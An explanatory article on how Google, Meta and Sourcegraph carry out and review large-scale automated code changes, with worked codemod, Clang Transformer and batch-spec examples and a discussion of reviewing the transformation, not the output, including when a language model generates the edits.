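# Reviewing the Transformation Instead of the Output in Large-Scale Automated Code Changes

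## What is a large-scale automated change, and why not read every line of it?

A large-scale change is a set of logically related edits to source code that is too big to commit in one step. Big software companies make them routinely, for example when a library gets a new interface and every program that calls the old one must be updated, or when a new version of a programming language makes a common idiom obsolete. According to Wright's *Large-Scale Changes*, infrastructure teams at Google may have to change hundreds of thousands of references to an old function or name, and the largest changes so far have touched millions. To make that many edits, an engineer writes a transformation, which is the rule, script or instruction that generates them, and a machine applies it across the codebase.

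Most large companies want someone to read a code change before it is merged, but nobody can read a million edits. Google, Meta and users of the code-search tool Sourcegraph handle this in much the same way. They review the transformation, split its output into small pieces, and rely on tests and a few expert approvers for the rest of the checking.

### How a change normally gets checked

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change, usually before it enters the codebase. The reviewer works from a diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. Google reviews essentially every change this way. One colleague has to agree that the code does what its author claims, and a code owner, whose approval the company requires for changes to that part of the code, has to agree that it belongs there. A third approval covers style, and one person often gives all three. This process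 is meant for changes small enough for a person to read. Google recommends about 200 lines, with first comments within about a day.

Machines do part of the checking too. A continuous integration system, or CI, builds the code and runs tests on every proposed change.

How far one change can reach depends on where a company keeps its code. Google keeps most of its code in a single shared repository, so any engineer can edit almost any file and send the edit to whoever can approve it. Other organisations spread their code over many repositories. Committing to all of them at once may be technically impossible, so even a modest rename can become a large-scale change. In a single repository, version control systems still handle commits of thousands of files poorly, and the more files a change touches, the more likely it is that somebody else edits one of them before the change is committed. Engineers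 therefore usually split the change into shards, small pieces that they test and commit separately. Google's tool for this is called Rosie.

### An example: from `sleep` to `sleep_ms`

Suppose an in-house Python library has a function `sleep(seconds)` that pauses a program. Its owners want to replace it with `sleep_ms(milliseconds)`, because the rest of the library counts in milliseconds and people keep passing the wrong unit. There are 20,000 calls to the old function in 8,000 files. Every call needs the new name and an argument a thousand times larger, and every program should still pause for exactly as long as before.

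The mix-up over units happens in practice. Wright's *Incremental Type Migration Using Type Algebra* reports around twenty existing bugs found when Google moved its C++ code from plain numbers to dedicated time types. In one common pattern, a caller passed milliseconds to a function that expected seconds.

The quickest way to make the change is to treat the code as text. This command for `sed`, a standard text-editing tool, finds `sleep(`, takes everything up to the next closing bracket, and multiplies it by 1,000:

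```
sed -E 's/\bsleep\(([^)]*)\)/sleep_ms(\1 * 1000)/g'
```

The command handles `sleep(5)` correctly, but it turns `sleep(a + b)` into `sleep_ms(a + b * 1000)`, which converts only `b`. Adding brackets to the replacement fixes that case, but `sleep(jitter() + 1)` then becomes `sleep_ms((jitter() * 1000) + 1)`, which adds a millisecond instead of a second. This happens because the command stops at the first closing bracket, even when that bracket closes a nested call. In *Lightweight Multi-Language Syntax Transformation with Parser Parser Combinators*, van Tonder and Le Goues (2019) make the general point that regular expressions, the pattern language behind such commands, cannot reliably recognise code with other code nested inside it.

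The alternative is to work on the syntax tree, the structured form of a program that a compiler builds from its text. In the tree for `fn(1, 2)` there is a node for the call, and beneath it a node for the name `fn` and one for each argument. Ordinary syntax trees drop comments and spacing. LibCST, a Python library for rewriting code, keeps both, which matters here because a tool that also reformatted every file it touched would bury the 20,000 edits in noise. With LibCST, the `sleep` change looks like this:

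```python
import libcst as cst
import libcst.matchers as m

OLD_CALL = m.Call(func=m.Name("sleep"),
                  args=[m.Arg(keyword=None, star="")])
NO_BRACKETS = (cst.Integer, cst.Float, cst.Name, cst.Call)

class SleepToSleepMs(cst.CSTTransformer):
    def leave_Call(self, original_node, updated_node):
        if not m.matches(updated_node, OLD_CALL):
            return updated_node
        seconds = updated_node.args[0].value
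        if not isinstance(seconds, NO_BRACKETS):
            seconds = seconds.with_changes(
                lpar=[cst.LeftParen()], rpar=[cst.RightParen()])
        product = cst.BinaryOperation(
            seconds, cst.Multiply(), cst.Integer("1000"))
        return updated_node.with_changes(
            func=cst.Name("sleep_ms"), args=[cst.Arg(product)])
```

A codemod is a program that rewrites source code. This one is deterministic, meaning that its rules fully determine its output and no language model is involved when it runs. LibCST calls `leave_Call` once for every function call in a file. The method returns the call unchanged unless it is a plain `sleep` with one ordinary argument, in which case it multiplies the argument by 1,000 and replaces the function name. The code adds brackets explicitly because LibCST prints only the brackets stored on a node. Without them, the codemod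 would make the same `a + b` mistake as the text command.

| Original | Text replacement | Codemod |
|---|---|---|
| `sleep(5)` | `sleep_ms(5 * 1000)` | `sleep_ms(5 * 1000)` |
| `sleep(a + b)` | `sleep_ms(a + b * 1000)` | `sleep_ms((a + b) * 1000)` |
| `sleep(min(delay, 30))` | `sleep_ms(min(delay, 30 * 1000))` | `sleep_ms(min(delay, 30) * 1000)` |
| `time.sleep(5)`, from another library | `time.sleep_ms(5 * 1000)` | unchanged |

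The third row shows the worst error. With a `delay` of 10, the original code pauses for ten seconds, but the code produced by text replacement pauses for ten milliseconds. The new code is valid Python, so a parser won't report an error.

The blog post *Tips for large-scale codemods* acknowledges that text replacement is less robust than a tree-based tool but recommends it because an engineer can start at once without learning the tool's interface. As a safeguard, the post suggests running the language's parser over the results and reverting every file that no longer parses. This check catches a mangled function definition but would catch nothing in the table above.

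The codemod would also have to correct the import line at the top of each file and confirm that `sleep` in that file is the library's function, since two libraries can use the same name. Text tools can get imports wrong too. plone-codemod's *Why libcst Instead of sed/regex* describes an example from Plone, a content-management system, where one statement imports three functions and a text command changes it to import all three from the same new module, although one of them had moved elsewhere.

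Rules can be much shorter than this one. Nearly the same change was made to the Linux kernel, in the opposite direction. Hariharan (2024), in *coccinelle*, wrote a rule for Coccinelle, a rewriting tool for C, that replaces `msecs_to_jiffies(C * 1000)` with `secs_to_jiffies(C)` wherever `C` is a constant. (A jiffy is the kernel's unit of time.) The rule uses one line to mark the code to remove and one to mark the code to add. Seven weeks later, Hariharan (2025) proposed extending it from constants to whole expressions, where brackets start to matter.

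### What reading everything would cost

Reviewing 20,000 edits at 30 seconds each takes about 167 hours, which is more than four weeks of one person's working time. Thirty seconds is a guess at how long it takes to find the line, check the unit and count the brackets. At ten seconds each, the review would still take about 56 hours.

How the review time is divided matters more than the total. Most of the calls will look like `sleep(5)` or `sleep(delay)`. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 are unusual. The reviewer then spends 165 hours confirming the same edit 19,800 times, and 100 minutes on the calls where judgement could make a difference. The 200 are also scattered among the rest, and a reviewer who has just approved four hundred identical lines is less alert for the next one. Wright calls the review of large commits tedious and even error-prone.

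In Google's time-type migration, tools produced 20,024 separate changes across 250 million lines of C++, and a person inspected each one. Reviewers approved more than 97% without comment. Most of the remaining comments suggested further improvements, and some were simply compliments. The few worries almost always came from people who did not know the new time library, and did not concern the correctness of the edit. The tools could analyse the whole codebase in under an hour, while testing and human review took much longer. Reviewers who made no comment may have checked carefully and found nothing, or may have barely looked. Either way, their review produced very little information about whether the edits were right.

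### Reviewing the rule

Reviewers can instead examine the rule once, check that the edits match what it generates, and read only the exceptions.

For the `sleep` change, the first step is to read about twenty lines of Python carefully. A reviewer might ask what happens to `sleep(0.5)`. The codemod turns it into `sleep_ms(0.5 * 1000)`, which passes the float 500.0, so the reviewer would check whether `sleep_ms` accepts floats. The answer covers every such call in 8,000 files. A reviewer can also ask for tests of the codemod itself. LibCST's *Working With Codemods* shows the usual form, which is a snippet before and after the change plus a case the codemod must leave alone. The first and last columns of the table above would be a decent starting point for these tests.

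Reviewing the transformation works better when its rule is easy to read. Wasserman (2013), in *Scalable, Example-Based Refactorings with Refaster*, describes how Google engineers who received automated changes to their Java code had trouble following the tree-manipulating programs behind them. Wasserman's remedy was Refaster, in which each rule is a pair of ordinary Java methods, one containing the old expression and one the new. Anyone who understands one such rule can quickly read the next.

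The exceptions are the cases that the rule missed or that something else disrupted. For example, the `sleep` codemod matches only unnamed arguments, so it skips `sleep(seconds=5)`, and somebody has to find those calls and fix them by hand or widen the rule. Similarly, a Refaster rule written for a call with a literal `false` misses calls where `false` is stored in a variable. Wright reports that expert approvers at Google use pattern-based tools to approve the shards that look as expected, and read only the small remainder that merge conflicts or tool malfunctions have made anomalous. Reading so little is justified only under certain conditions, the most important being that the same rule applied to the same file always gives the same edit.

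Companies use large-scale automated changes to rename things, move callers from one library to another, delete dead code and keep up with new versions of languages and compilers. Wasserman notes that the team that maintains Google's core Java libraries moved every caller off 156 old interfaces in 2012 alone, and that some of those migrations spread over thousands of files. The largest series of changes that Wright records deleted more than a billion lines in three days, mostly from an obsolete part of the repository that had already moved elsewhere. Wright also says, without giving a count, that the majority of Google's large-scale changes have "near-zero functional impact" and are widespread textual updates for clarity, speed or future compatibility. The `sleep` change is one of these, and it helps the reviewer a great deal to know that the code should behave as it did before.

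### When the generator is a language model

When a language model makes the changes, the transformation is a prompt. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules in a prompt as an informal description of the task, whereas a codemod has an exact pattern to match. Google wanted that looseness for migrations in which the surrounding code varied too much for anyone to write out every case. But a model that converts `sleep` calls might write `5000` in one file and `5 * 1000` in the next, rename a variable in a third, and get the `min` case wrong in a fourth, and a reviewer who had read only the prompt could not tell which file had which edit. Google's engineers therefore review model-written edits the way they review any other code. At Meta, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues,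 2026), a deterministic codemod is vetted once, and its diffs (Meta's word for submitted changes) can then skip individual AI review, but every diff generated by a language model has to pass its own checks. Checking each edit brings back the work that reviewing the rule was supposed to save, when reviewers already have more code to check. Over one year, the lines in a typical human-submitted diff at Meta rose by 105.9% and the number of diffs per developer by 51%, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. This raises the question of whether reviewing the transformation can still replace reading the output when a model writes the edits, and if it can't, what could.

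## How does Google carry a sweeping change from proposal to commit?

Google takes a large-scale change through four phases: authorization, change creation, shard management and cleanup. Wright describes them in the 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google* and warns that the boundaries between them are vague. Roughly, a committee approves the plan, an engineer generates the edits, the Rosie tool tests and commits them in small pieces, and automated checks then discourage people from bringing the old code back.

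### Why Google gave up single huge commits

According to Wright, Google abandoned sweeping single commits long ago, and the largest change it can make in one commit has shrunk as the codebase has grown. But *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) lists as an advantage of a single repository that a developer can rename a function across hundreds or thousands of files in one commit without breaking any builds. Wasserman also wrote in 2013 that changes to all of Google's Java code did not necessarily need splitting. These accounts are consistent if single commits stop working at around a few thousand files.

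A sweeping change is hard to make in one commit because Google's repository is so large and changes so often. In January 2015, by Potvin and Levenberg's count, it held about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, and on a typical workday people committed 16,000 changes and automated systems another 24,000. Suppose an engineer edits 8,000 files in one commit and runs every test that the edits could affect. Adam Bender, in a case study within Wright's chapter, says that a large enough change can mean running every test at Google, which can take more than six hours. At 40,000 commits a day, spread evenly, people and automated systems would make about 10,000 other commits in that time. If one of them alters a line that the engineer has also altered, the engineer has to merge the two versions and perhaps test again. A small company can avoid this by making the change at a weekend,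 or by passing a token around the team so that only its holder may commit, but at Google somebody is always committing.

In a centralised version control system, a large commit can also block everyone else from writing while it is in progress. And when a test fails, an engineer can easily find the cause in a change of 25 files, but finding it among 10,000 is much harder. Small changes run many of the same tests repeatedly, which Google accepts because machine time costs much less than the time an engineer spends tracking down a failure.

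Splitting the change creates a new requirement. For weeks or months some callers will use the old interface and others the new one, and both have to work. Google's engineers therefore usually start with a backward-compatible change and remove the old pattern only when nothing refers to it any more. For the `sleep` example, the library's owners would add `sleep_ms` and turn the old function into a forwarder:

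```python
def sleep(seconds):
    sleep_ms(seconds * 1000)
```

The 8,000 files can now switch to `sleep_ms` in any order, but `sleep` must call `sleep_ms`, not the reverse. If `sleep_ms` called `sleep`, the codemod would find `sleep(ms / 1000)` inside the library and rewrite it as `sleep_ms((ms / 1000) * 1000)`, and the function would call itself until Python raised an error. Wasserman warns of this fault in Refaster, which sometimes tried to rewrite the new interface in terms of itself.

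### Authorization

Google did not always require approval for large changes. Making a change used to take about as much effort as reviewing it, because an engineer had to edit every file involved. As the tools improved, one engineer could generate a huge number of edits in an afternoon and leave the reviewing to colleagues across the company. If the `sleep` change became 800 shards and each took five minutes to review, it would take about 67 hours of other people's time. Wright gives this imbalance as the reason for the approval step. Potvin and Levenberg date the formal process to 2013 and report that it led to a fall in the number of commits through Rosie from 2013 to 2014. The committee therefore reduced the volume of changes, but the missing changes were not necessarily the ones least worth making.

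To get approval, the author writes a short document that explains the reason for the change, estimates how many shards it will produce, and answers likely questions from reviewers. The owners of the affected interface review the proposal as domain experts. It then goes to an email list of about a dozen people who oversee the whole process and weigh the benefit of the change against reviewers' time and the disturbance to the repository. They commonly ask the author to send every shard to one global approver, who can approve changes anywhere in the repository. The group can fast-track an obvious change and often approves a family of related changes at once.

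The committee rarely refuses a change, and Wright reports that it has rejected outright only those it considered dangerous or of extremely low value. His example of a dangerous change is converting every `NULL` in the C++ code to `nullptr`, the newer way to write an empty pointer. He doesn't explain the danger, but one is that the replacement can change which code runs. `NULL` is usually an integer constant, and `nullptr` never is, so if a function has one version that takes a number and another that takes a pointer, `NULL` can select the first where `nullptr` selects the second. His example of a low-value change is converting British spelling to American, or the reverse. The bar for approval has since dropped, as the committee has gained experience and the changes have come to take less effort.

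Small changes can still be worth making. An early Google library had files named `stl_util.h` and `map-util.h`, and engineers who mixed up the underscore and the hyphen found out only when a build failed, sometimes after a long wait. The library's developers fixed the name everywhere with a couple of weeks of background work, and these build failures became less common. But the committee may advise against correcting a common typo if nothing will stop people from making it again.

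Most proposals come from the infrastructure teams that own the old and new systems. If every team had to update its own code, each would have to learn the same migration from scratch, and most would gain too little to be interested. Wright also finds that voluntary migrations seldom finish, partly because engineers writing new code copy existing code that uses the old interface. A few dozen engineers make large-scale changes on behalf of tens of thousands. The teams whose code they change can question an edit and can appeal to the committee, but they can't veto the whole change. They have rarely appealed.

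### Creating the edits

After getting approval, the author has to find every place that needs changing. Google has an index called Kythe that maps how the parts of its codebase refer to one another, so an engineer or a program can look up all the callers of a given function. The index distinguishes the library's `sleep` from another library's function of the same name.

The main rewriting tool for C++ is ClangMR, described in *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* (2013). Wright, Jasper and colleagues built it by combining Clang, a C++ compiler whose parts other programs can use, with MapReduce, Google's framework for spreading one computation over many machines. Chandler Carruth had presented the idea at the 2011 developers' meeting of LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang. According to the abstract of his talk, *Clang MapReduce*, Google could compile, analyse and refactor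 its entire codebase in minutes.

First, Clang parses each source file, together with everything it includes, into a syntax tree. The engineer supplies a matcher, which describes a pattern of nodes to look for, and code that runs on each match and writes out an edit. Each edit records a file, a position, the text to remove and the text to insert. The trees are independent, so thousands of machines can process them at the same time, and the tool gathers their edits at the end. Many source files include the same header, so hundreds of machines can produce the same edit to that header, and the tool must keep only one copy.

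Suppose the `sleep` function had been a C++ one, `base::Sleep`. In the notation of LLVM's *Clang Transformer Tutorial*, a newer open-source way of writing such rules, the change could look like this:

```cpp
makeRule(
    callExpr(callee(functionDecl(hasName("::base::Sleep"))),
             hasArgument(0, expr().bind("seconds"))),
    changeTo(cat("base::SleepMs(", expression("seconds"), " * 1000)")),
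    cat("Use base::SleepMs"));
```

The first part, the matcher, finds calls to `base::Sleep` and labels the argument `seconds`. The `changeTo` line builds the replacement, and `expression` adds parentheses when the argument needs them. When a machine reaches `base::Sleep(a + b)` in `poller.cc`, it emits an edit that replaces those 18 characters with `base::SleepMs((a + b) * 1000)`.

The Python codemod in section 1 looked only for the name `sleep`. Clang works out which function each call refers to before the matcher runs, so this rule leaves another library's `Sleep` alone. Wright finds large automated changes much easier in languages like C++, where the compiler checks types, than in Python, Ruby or JavaScript. A tool can also use the compiler's information to decide when not to make a change. In the time-type migration, a variable with a name like `deadline_seconds` could equally well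 have held a length of time or a moment in time. Each wrong guess would have caused errors in later rewrites, so the tools waited for evidence from how the program used the variable.

A compiler-based tool can analyze only the code that the compiler processes. Chromium's *Clang Tool Refactoring*, a guide for engineers on Google's open-source browser project, warns that running a tool on the Windows build won't update code meant only for Unix-like systems, so a global change often needs one run per configuration. C++ macros, which the compiler expands before parsing the program, also cause problems for these tools. In the time-type migration, macros and templates caused fewer than ten failures in 250 million lines, all of which showed up as compile errors that engineers fixed by hand.

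Java has a similar system, JavacFlume, which recompiles every Java file from a daily snapshot of the codebase and outputs text replacements, usually within 5 to 20 minutes. Refaster, which runs on top of JavacFlume, checks that each candidate expression's syntax tree has the same shape as the rule's "before" example, that the code calls the same version of each method, and that the Java type checker accepts the expressions that fill the example's placeholders. Assembling the inputs takes most of the running time, so Wasserman saw little reason to make the matching faster.

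After the rewriting tool finishes, a formatter such as `clang-format` lays out the code, so the engineer who wrote the rule above doesn't have to worry about whether `base::SleepMs((a + b) * 1000)` makes a line too long. Wright says engineers at Google would never have accepted large automated changes without this step. Edits that look as if a person wrote them are easier for reviewers and later readers. The time-type tools also renamed some variables, changing `deadline_seconds` to `deadline` once its type made the unit redundant, because reviewers in the pilot had preferred it.

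Google's rule of thumb is that an engineer should learn the large-scale change tools once a change needs more than about 500 edits. At two minutes an edit, 500 edits take about 17 hours, so the rule amounts to a guess that learning the tools takes a couple of days. Engineers who already know the tools switch to them after far fewer edits, and for smaller jobs they may use `sed` or a shell script.

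Occasionally people have to generate the changes themselves. In early 2017, a flaw in the Apache Commons library left many Java programs open to attack, including open-source projects on GitHub. More than 50 Google employees identified the affected projects and sent over 2,600 patches, in an effort called Operation RoseHub. That worked for an emergency in which each project needed the same small upgrade. In an ordinary migration, the author wants to be able to rerun the tool, because colleagues keep adding new uses of the old interface and editing files that the change has already touched.

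### Sharding with Rosie

The author gives the edits to Rosie as one very large set, or as several if the version control system can't hold them all at once. Rosie splits them into shards along project directories and ownership rules, so that each shard goes to people who can approve it. Shards may be committed in any order, so edits that depend on each other, such as one to a C++ header and one to the file that implements it, must go in the same shard.

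Each shard then goes through its own pipeline, which Google calls test, mail and submit. Rosie runs the tests that the shard's files could affect and, if they pass, mails the shard to a global approver or a code owner. It chooses among the owners of that part of the code by how well each is likely to be able to review the shard, and adds more reviewers if the first doesn't respond. Before submission, it also runs each project's own checks, except some that enforce only local preferences, such as rules about the layout of a change description. It ignores failures that existed before the change. Once the shard is approved and passes the checks again, Rosie commits it.

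Rosie also limits how many shards of one change can be outstanding, and runs them at low priority, so that a migration doesn't overload the shared test machines. In the time-type migration, Wright kept to 50 outstanding changes at a time to spare reviewers. If a shard takes one day on average from mailing to commit, a cap of 50 allows 50 commits a day, and the 20,024 changes of that migration would need about 400 days. The migration actually took "many months". Rewriting took so little of that time that only raising the cap or shortening the wait for tests and approval could have sped it up.

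Where neither limit is as restrictive, the numbers are much larger. Wright says Rosie lets Google create, test, review and submit thousands of changes a day. According to Bender, 10% to 20% of the changes in a typical project come from large-scale changes, so people outside a project make a substantial part of the edits to it. These figures describe Google around 2020, before language models wrote much of its code.

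### The `scoped_ptr` migration

The best-documented example is the replacement of a C++ type called `scoped_ptr`. A program has to free the memory it allocates, and forgetting to do so is a common bug. Google had long used its own `scoped_ptr` to prevent this, because it holds an object and destroys it automatically when the surrounding block of code ends. In 2011 the C++ standard introduced `std::unique_ptr`, which does the same job and also prevents some other mistakes. Google's code had more than 500,000 references to the old type across millions of files, and replacing them was the largest change the company had attempted.

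Several engineers worked on the migration in parallel over several months. They changed references from `scoped_ptr` to its replacement, while gradually altering `scoped_ptr` itself to behave more like that replacement. Wright reports that at the peak they committed more than 700 changes a day, touching more than 15,000 files. That is about 21 files per change, close to the size at which he says a failing test is easy to trace. Google has since sometimes managed ten times that daily rate.

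At 15,000 files a day, the engineers could have covered 500,000 references in about 33 days, even if each had been in its own file. The migration took much longer, partly because the peak rate didn't last the whole time and partly because of the long tail that Wright describes. Some programs relied on small quirks in the old type's behaviour. Other engineers kept changing the same code. Some uses were in code generated by other programs, where the rewriting tools couldn't find them. The team fixed these by hand as the tests exposed them.

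Widely used functions that took a `scoped_ptr` as a parameter were the hardest part. Changing such a function breaks every caller that still passes the old type, and changing the callers first breaks them too. The engineers considered building a system to change a function and all its callers in one commit, but feared that the commits would be too large. Instead they made the old name an alias, a second name for the new type. In simplified form:

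```cpp
template <typename T>
using scoped_ptr = std::unique_ptr<T>;
```

From then on the compiler treated the two names as the same type, so a function that took one also accepted the other. The engineers could replace the old name with the new one as plain text, a shard at a time, and then delete the alias. These edits could not change what a program did, and most mistakes in them would stop the code from compiling, so hundreds of thousands of them needed much less scrutiny. The alias concentrated the risk in one short definition, which a person could read and which the engineers had spent months preparing for.

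### Cleanup

Some migrations aim to delete the old system, while in others the author moves only the most valuable uses and leaves the rest to disappear as people rewrite the code around them. Wright admits that the systems Google most wants to disappear tend to last.

Before deleting the old interface, engineers must be certain that nobody uses it. Potvin and Levenberg point out that a single repository makes this possible, because an engineer can check every caller in one place. In the `sleep` change, this check would find the calls written as `sleep(seconds=5)`, which the codemod skipped and the forwarder has kept working.

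Engineers may also add new uses of the old code by copying an old example, committing work that began before the migration, or typing the familiar name out of habit. Google's Tricorder, a platform that runs automated analysis on code under review, flags any new use of an interface marked as obsolete, and Wright says this has worked well. For the time types, Google runs the migration tools themselves as review checks, so an engineer who writes the old pattern sees the replacement before committing. For some kinds of bug, the compiler team adds a warning, finds and fixes every existing instance in the repository, and then makes the compiler reject the pattern.

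## How do Meta and Sourcegraph run the same kind of change?

Meta also keeps its code in one very large repository, but it has gone further than Google in accepting edits that nobody reads. Sourcegraph sells a tool to companies whose code sits in hundreds or thousands of separate repositories, often each with a different owner.

### Meta's codemod tools

Meta, then called Facebook, started with *codemod*, a Python script that takes a regular expression and a replacement. An example in its documentation replaces the old HTML `<font>` tag with a `<span>` of the same colour. For each match, the script shows a coloured diff, and the engineer accepts it, rejects it or edits the line by hand. This saves typing, but somebody still has to review every edit, so the 20,000 `sleep` calls would take about as long to check as before. The engineer also sees only what the pattern matches. The `<font>` pattern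 expects the colour to come first, so it would skip `<font size="2" color="red">` without any warning.

The later tools work on syntax trees and make changes without stopping for confirmation. Facebook's *jscodeshift*, for JavaScript and TypeScript, runs a transformation over many files, tries to preserve the style of the original code, and reports how many files it changed. Engineers at Instagram, which Meta owns, wrote the Python library LibCST, which the `sleep` codemod in section 1 uses. Meta (2023) also built its Python linter, Fixit, on LibCST, so engineers can use the same library to rewrite an old pattern and to flag new uses of it.

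LibCST's guide includes a small codemod that replaces a repeated string with a named constant. A shortened version looks like this:

```python
import libcst as cst
from libcst.codemod import CodemodTest, VisitorBasedCodemodCommand
from libcst.codemod.visitors import AddImportsVisitor

class UseConstant(VisitorBasedCodemodCommand):
    DESCRIPTION = "Replace a repeated string with a named constant."

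    def __init__(self, context, text, constant):
        super().__init__(context)
        self.text = text
        self.constant = constant

    def leave_SimpleString(self, original_node, updated_node):
        if updated_node.evaluated_value != self.text:
            return updated_node
        AddImportsVisitor.add_needed_import(
            self.context, "config.regions", self.constant)
        return cst.Name(self.constant)
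```

LibCST calls `leave_SimpleString` for every ordinary string in a file. If the string has the wrong contents, the method returns it unchanged. Otherwise it puts the constant's name in place of the string and asks LibCST to import the constant at the top of the file. The unit tests take the before-and-after form described in section 1:

```python
class UseConstantTest(CodemodTest):
    TRANSFORM = UseConstant

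    def test_leaves_other_strings_alone(self):
        code = 'region = "eu-west-2"'
        self.assertCodemod(code, code, text="eu-west", constant="EU_WEST")

    def test_replaces_string_and_adds_import(self):
        before = 'region = "eu-west"'
        after = """
            from config.regions import EU_WEST

            region = EU_WEST
        """
        self.assertCodemod(before, after, text="eu-west", constant="EU_WEST")
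```

A reviewer who has never used LibCST can read these tests to see what the codemod does and more easily notice missing cases. For example, `config/regions.py` contains the line `EU_WEST = "eu-west"`. The codemod would change it to `EU_WEST = EU_WEST`, and Python could no longer load the file. The version that LibCST's guide presents as the simplest has the same problem. An engineer can exclude that file in LibCST's configuration, but only after someone notices the problem. The codemod also assumes that every `"eu-west"` in the codebase means the same region, which no unit test can confirm.

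### CodemodService and Blanket AutoAccept

At Meta, engineers give a configuration to an internal service called CodemodService, which runs the codemod over the whole repository and sends out the diffs. According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), the service handles hundreds of kinds of automated change, including formatting, large interface migrations, removing finished experiments, and adding types to Python and to Hack, Meta's own language for server code.

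In November 2022, Meta (2022) described its rule for code review as "every diff must be reviewed, without exception." By 2026 it had a policy called Blanket AutoAccept, which Adams and colleagues describe as the least restrictive route into the codebase. Under this policy, diffs from a vetted deterministic codemod skip both individual AI review and the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. Meta sets no daily limit on these diffs and doesn't ask for a record of earlier safe ones. Its standard exclusions still apply, which elsewhere in the system cover open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules, and code that needs extra reviews.

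The policy depends heavily on the vetting, which Adams and colleagues describe only as review and approval of the codemod itself. If the vetting missed the `config/regions.py` problem, nobody would read the diff that broke the file, and Meta would depend on its tests to stop it. At Google, a global approver using pattern-based tools would probably approve the same diff, because it looks like the others. So the two companies differ less on this kind of error than their rules suggest. They differ more when a merge conflict or a malfunction produces an odd-looking edit, since Google's approver reads those. Adams and colleagues report revert and incident rates for Meta's automated review system as a whole, but not for Blanket AutoAccept alone, so it's not possible to tell from the published figures how safe the policy is.

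### Deleting dead code

Meta had years of experience with automatic deletion before Blanket AutoAccept. Its Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF) finds and removes unused code and data. Meta calls SCARF its first fully automated code change to run company-wide, and engineers built CodemodService alongside it.

SCARF combines a graph of which pieces of code refer to which others, extracted from compilers, with records of what happens when the software runs. In one of Meta's examples, a Python table maps the web address `/photos/` to the code that handles it. That entry makes the code appear to be in use, but if the logs contain no requests for the address, SCARF can delete the entry and then the code. An earlier version examined each function or variable separately. SCARF now analyzes the whole graph, so it can also remove groups of functions that call only one another. This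 change increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

Meta's publications differ on how long SCARF took to delete over 100 million lines of code. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) reports over 104 million lines in the last year, along with 12.8 million data assets. *Automating product deprecation* (2023) reports the same number of assets for the last year but spreads more than 100 million lines over five years. The five-year figure is more likely, because *Automating dead code cleanup* repeats it and adds a count of over 370,000 change requests. That works out to roughly 270 lines per request and 200 requests a day.

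The errors mostly occur when a program calls code by a name stored in a string, because the graph can miss that call. SCARF therefore also searches the codebase for the name as plain text and keeps the code when in doubt. Some wrong deletions have still reached production. When an engineer rejects a deletion in review, Meta uses the case to improve the analysis. In some languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to accept and merge deletions automatically. This saves reviewers' time, but in those languages Meta will learn about a new kind of hidden reference from a failing test or a broken product.

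### Sourcegraph's batch spec

Sourcegraph began with code search, and its Batch Changes product uses a search to decide where a change should run. Sourcegraph's *Batch Changes* describes the product as a way to open pull requests in every affected repository and track them until they merge. A pull request is a proposed set of edits that other people can review before it is merged. GitHub and GitLab, which host many companies' repositories, both use pull requests, though GitLab calls them merge requests.

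The author writes the whole change in one file, called a batch spec. This one is adapted from examples in Sourcegraph's *Batch Spec YAML Reference*. It changes how programs in the Go language turn an integer into text:

```yaml
version: 2
name: sprintf-to-itoa
description: Format integers with strconv.Itoa

on:
  - repositoriesMatchingQuery: 'patterntype:regexp lang:go fmt\.Sprintf\("%d", \w+\)'

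steps:
  - run: |
      comby 'fmt.Sprintf("%d", :[v])' 'strconv.Itoa(:[v])' \
        .go -matcher .go -exclude-dir vendor -in-place
    container: comby/comby
  - run: gofmt -w .
    container: golang:1.25-alpine

changesetTemplate:
  title: Format integers with strconv.Itoa
  body: Both calls give the same text, and strconv.Itoa is faster.
  branch: sprintf-to-itoa
  commit:
    message: Format integers with strconv.Itoa
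  published: false
```

The `version` line sets the file format. The `name` identifies the batch change, so if the author applies an edited spec with the same name, Sourcegraph updates the existing change and its pull requests.

The `on` section holds the search that selects repositories, in this case those with Go code that calls `fmt.Sprintf("%d", ...)` on a plain variable. The search decides only where the steps run, and a mismatch between the search and the steps is easy to miss. In the search, `\w+` matches a name like `count` but not `len(items)`, so Sourcegraph will skip a repository in which every call formats an expression like `len(items)`, even though the rewriting command would have handled those calls.

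Sourcegraph runs the `steps` for each selected repository inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own installed programs. The first step uses comby, a rewriting tool that grew out of van Tonder's research. In its patterns, `:[v]` stands for any expression, including one with nested brackets. The second step runs Go's formatter. The resulting file changes become the diff for that repository.

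The `changesetTemplate` section sets the title, description, branch and commit message of each pull request. "Changeset" is Sourcegraph's word for a pull request or its equivalent on another service. With `published: false`, Sourcegraph prepares the pull requests but doesn't open them.

A company with one large repository can add a section to the same file to split the result. `workspaces` runs the steps separately in each project, such as every directory with a `package.json` file. `transformChanges` groups the edits by directory. Each file goes to the last matching directory in the list, even if an earlier one is more specific, so if the author lists `go/utils/time` and then `go/utils`, Sourcegraph opens a pull request only for `go/utils`.

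### From preview to merge

The author first runs `src batch preview`, which computes every diff and prints a link to a page that shows them. In Sourcegraph's walkthrough, the author checks the diffs there and clicks Apply, which records the batch change without touching any repository. Sourcegraph pushes the branches and opens the pull requests in a separate publishing step. The author can publish a few first, by hand or with a list of repository names in the spec.

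Starting small would be wise because the spec has a bug. `gofmt` formats a file but doesn't change its imports, so the new call won't compile in a file that doesn't already import `strconv`. A file that still imports `fmt` but no longer uses it won't compile either. Sourcegraph's reference page has the same two steps, and so the same bug. The preview would show one-line edits that look correct, and the author would probably learn of the bug from CI.

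Sourcegraph shows whether each pull request is open, merged or closed, whether CI has passed, and whether reviewers have approved it or asked for changes. A burndown chart shows the proportion merged over time. In this case the first few pull requests would show failed checks, and the author would replace `gofmt` with `goimports`, which formats code and also adds and removes imports.

The author then previews the edited spec to see what will change in the open pull requests, and applies it. Sourcegraph overwrites the old commits with new ones. If the edited search matches more repositories, Sourcegraph creates pull requests for them. If a repository no longer matches or its steps produce no edits, Sourcegraph closes its pull request. If the author changes the branch name, Sourcegraph closes the old pull request and creates a new one.

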